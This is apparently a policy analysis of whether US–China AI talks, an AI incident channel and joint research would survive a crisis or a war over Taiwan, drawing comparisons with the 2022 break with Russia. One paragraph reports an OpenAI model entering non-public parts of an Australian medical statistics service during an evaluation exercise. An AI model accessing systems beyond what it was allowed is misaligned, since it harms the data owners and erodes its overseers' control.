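The official AI dialogue has no treaty, budget or shared equipment, and either government can end it by not attending. The closest Russian parallel is the strategic stability dialogue, which the United States broke off over the invasion. In a war over Taiwan, the AI dialogue would very probably stop at once, even if American forces were not fighting.

AI contact could also stop over a much smaller dispute. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and cancelled military safety meetings over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If Geopolitechs is right that China treats AI talks much as it treated climate talks, it may well withhold them after a similar visit or a large arms sale to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi linked Taiwan to the whole US–China relationship and urged the United States to "avoid major setbacks".

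However, the first session of the AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks, and none of China's eight countermeasures in 2022 affected trade talks. China wanted lower tariffs and access to chips in 2026, so it would lose more by suspending trade talks than it did by cancelling a meeting of naval officers. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks may therefore protect it during a minor dispute over Taiwan. This arrangement would not help in a war, when sanctions would probably disrupt trade talks too, and it exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes unrelated to Taiwan or AI.

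How the dialogue would resume is much harder to predict. Arctic experts resumed work in writing after 18 months and by video a few months later, but ministers did not take part. By analogy, American and Chinese specialists might first exchange methods for testing AI models. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had expected the dialogue to cover such methods. This exchange would be easier to defend than a ministerial meeting because specialists can hold it without publicity.

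China's own record suggests the opposite order, with leaders meeting before lower-level contact resumes. Climate talks resumed after Xi met Biden in Bali, and military contact resumed after the two met in California. Norway, as chair of the Arctic Council, could also negotiate with each government separately, and the Council already had working groups and a secretariat. Nobody has those advantages in a dialogue between two countries. Contact could still resume at the technical level, but a leaders' meeting looks like the more likely starting point.

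The promises about human control are different because they involve no meetings that a government could cancel. Neither government would have much reason to renounce them in a war, since both want to avoid a nuclear launch that no leader ordered. It is less clear whether the promises would affect what either military does. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise both could use the phrase while giving their machines different amounts of freedom. After Russia suspended New START, American analysts could still observe missile launches and study satellite pictures. They would have much less evidence of whether an officer had really considered an AI system's recommendation or had approved it in two seconds.

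### The incident channel

The AI incident channel matters most in this comparison because it would be most useful in a crisis. It is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

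The channel might have to handle intrusions by AI models. In June 2026, EconoTimes reports, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian medical statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual records. If a similar model entered a Chinese government network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from an American company's computers and would have to judge, perhaps within minutes, whether Washington had ordered it.

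A warning would help only if several people acted in time. The company would have to notice the incident and tell the US government. US officials would have to decide it was serious enough to report, then contact a Chinese counterpart, who would have to answer, believe the message and get it to the officials deciding how to respond. The Russian record is mainly evidence about whether anyone would answer. The other steps depend on arrangements that the two governments have not made public.

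Missile launch notices are a useful comparison for how precise the rules need to be. Everyone knows what counts as a launch, and the government giving notice has planned it. An AI incident is unplanned, its cause may be unknown for days, and reporting it means admitting a failure. Officials on both sides therefore have reason to wait and investigate, just when a fast message would do the most good. Jiang's proposal partly addresses this by letting a government report that an incident is still under investigation.

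The forecast depends on the kind of conflict.

**In a crisis before any fighting**, China could easily leave a call on the channel unanswered. It declined the Pentagon's call after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023. According to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in AsiaOne's report on the experts' proposals, Chinese officials won't talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response. That can take days, and an AI incident may require a faster answer. China might also treat the channel as part of the dialogue and suspend both. The evidence for this forecast is fairly good because it comes from China's own behaviour, but the channel is new, and Beijing may give its staff more freedom to respond.

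A war in which the United States supplies Taiwan but does not fight is the closest match to Ukraine, where Russian officers answered test calls on the deconfliction line. China would have a strong reason to avoid drawing American forces in by mistake, so the AI channel would probably stay open or reopen quickly, though the two sides might rarely use it. This prediction deserves moderate confidence at best, because the Ukraine line connected two militaries and it is unclear whether soldiers or civilians would run the AI channel.

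In a war between American and Chinese forces, both militaries would be attacking each other's networks on purpose. A message that one intrusion was an accident would be hard to believe, and a government could send it as cover for a real attack. Reporting a malfunction would also reveal a weakness to the enemy. The channel could still help in a few cases where a misunderstanding would hurt both sides, above all if an AI system interfered with nuclear command. The Russian record offers almost no evidence about this scenario.

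Warnings about criminals or terrorists with a dangerous model might survive a break in ties better than any of these military uses, because they would reveal little about either country's forces and both governments would want them. Germany made a similar exception for nuclear safety when it froze scientific ties with Russia in 2022.

The Russian cases also suggest how to make the channel last. Launch notices continued after Russia suspended New START because a separate agreement required them. The US and Chinese governments announced the AI channel together with the AI dialogue, but they could still give the channel its own agreement and staff, so that suspending the dialogue would not automatically suspend the channel. Regular tests would also show whether anyone answers. The military memorandum agreed in September may provide some of this, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

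### Unofficial talks and joint papers

Unofficial talks would probably continue in some form because they don't need a government decision to go ahead. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019, outlasted the two-year freeze in official talks and was still producing proposals in 2026. A war would bring stronger pressures. If Washington sanctioned Tsinghua as it did the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, even organising a joint event could require legal advice or a licence. Chinese participants work at state universities and would need their employers' permission to travel. The most likely result is fewer meetings, held online or in a third country, among people whom both governments already trust.

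Such groups might be most useful for preparing official talks. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue, calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests a shared vocabulary and joint exercises on AI-related risks. Researchers can work on both before their governments are ready to meet.

Joint papers would fall more slowly than official contact and would not disappear. The share of Russian research with American co-authors fell by about a third after the invasion. If China's share of American computer science research fell by the same proportion, it would go from about 33 percent to about 22 percent. This is only an illustration, because one figure is a share of Russian research and the other a share of American research, and because AI is more sensitive than most of what Russians and Americans studied together. But it suggests that much joint work could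 survive even a serious break.

Formal bans would explain only part of the decline. Flights across the Pacific might stop, and consulates might refuse visas. Editors and conference organisers would also have to interpret new sanctions quickly. The engineering association IEEE faced a similar problem in May 2019, when the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on an export-control list. IEEE barred Huawei staff from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. In a war, officials would be slower to clarify the rules, and fewer editors would ask them to.

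AI researchers often release papers and code online for free, which could soften the loss by letting them learn from one another without a visa, a bank transfer or a co-author. But reading is a poor substitute for working together, especially in safety research, where a tester may need access to a model that its developer has not released.

### No space station for AI

The United States and China share no AI system that needs both of them to run. Their economies depend on each other. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs in 2025. But stopping either trade would not put a crew in immediate danger, as a sudden break on the space station would have. ExoMars and eROSITA show that governments will accept years of delay when lost work is the only harm from a break.

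China's demand for American chips also appears to be weakening. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, while China builds up its own production. He also says Chinese producers are many years behind, a judgement that supports his policy of restricting their access. If he is right about the orders, chip sales give neither government much reason to protect the relationship.

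The United States could not easily repeat the space station arrangement with China, even in space. Since 2011, Congress has attached the Wolf Amendment to NASA's budget. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless Congress specifically allows it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the contact poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The ban would cover even a seat swap with no payment between the two sides, because NASA would still spend money on carrying it out.

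Officials also applied the Wolf Amendment more broadly than Congress required. In 2013 a NASA research centre turned away Chinese astronomers who wanted to attend a conference on its Kepler telescope. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, and Wolf said his law did not cover such a meeting. NASA then let the Chinese astronomers apply.

Congress could attach a condition like the NASA restriction to the agencies that run AI talks. It has renewed that restriction year after year, whether relations were good or bad, which suggests that a ban passed in the first weeks of a war over Taiwan might long outlast the war.

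### The sceptics' case

Some American officials doubt that the two countries should go far with AI talks. Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent, who negotiated the channel, argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

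The worry behind these statements is reasonable. China could use talks to learn how American laboratories test their models, ask for looser chip controls in return for attending, and ignore any promise it made. Critics of the science agreement made a similar complaint. The Washington Times (2024) cited a Congressional Research Service report, which found that China had cooperated inconsistently under the agreement. Every new dialogue also gives China something else to suspend in protest, as it did when it stopped nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan.

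Chinese experts have their own reservations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and model testing but says that China would not accept rules on risk that the United States defined alone.

The sceptics are probably right that talks will not make either country slow down. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, is more favourable to dialogue but agrees that the September measures would not restrain innovation, shift the balance of AI power or provide a way to verify compliance. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

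That description also narrows the sceptics' case. A warning line does not require the United States to slow its laboratories or trust China's intentions. It could do harm if American officials relied on it and nobody answered, or if they believed a false message, but those risks are better reasons to keep other sources of information than to go without the line. The objection to sharing technical work is stronger. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with information that reveals nothing sensitive, though that may leave little worth sharing.

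### Where the comparison is weak

Writers on US–China AI talks more often compare them with the Cold War than with the 2022 break with Russia. Lonergan examines US–Soviet confidence-building measures, and EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche on crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. The Science4Peace Forum came closer to connecting the 2022 break with US–China contact when it made a prediction about China and CERN, but that prediction concerned shared research facilities, not AI.

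The comparison's most serious weakness is that Western countries such as Germany and the United States cut scientific ties with Russia without fighting it. If American forces defended Taiwan, Ukraine's scientific ties with Russia, which shrank rapidly, would be a better guide than Germany's. The First World War is another warning, because scientists largely lost touch with recent work in enemy countries, though they had no internet for sharing papers.

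AI, unlike permafrost research, is also a military technology. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. Governments may therefore treat AI researchers less like Russian climate scientists and more like Russian hypersonics specialists, who could be imprisoned for their foreign contacts. AI's military dangers also give both governments a reason to keep some contact on AI risks, just as nuclear channels stayed open. On balance, joint AI research is more vulnerable than the Russian averages suggest, but a narrow warning channel has a better chance than ordinary scientific ties had.

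The United States does much more joint research with China than it did with Russia, but this probably affects how much work would survive a break more than how quickly governments would order one. American universities and companies would lose far more than they did in the break with Russia, so they would lobby for exceptions. However, Germany's close research ties with Russia did not delay its freeze in 2022.

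In 2022 Western institutions cut ties first, in response to the invasion, and Russia tightened its own controls later. Beijing might instead cut contact before any fighting began, to warn Washington against supporting Taiwan. An American forecast that starts on the first day of a war could miss the period when communication through the incident channel is most likely to stop.

It is also uncertain how many other countries would join the United States in cutting ties. The West largely acted together in 2022, but a war in Asia might divide it. If European governments kept working with China, Chinese researchers would keep the kind of Western partners that Russians lost, and an American and a Chinese researcher might still meet at a conference in Paris.
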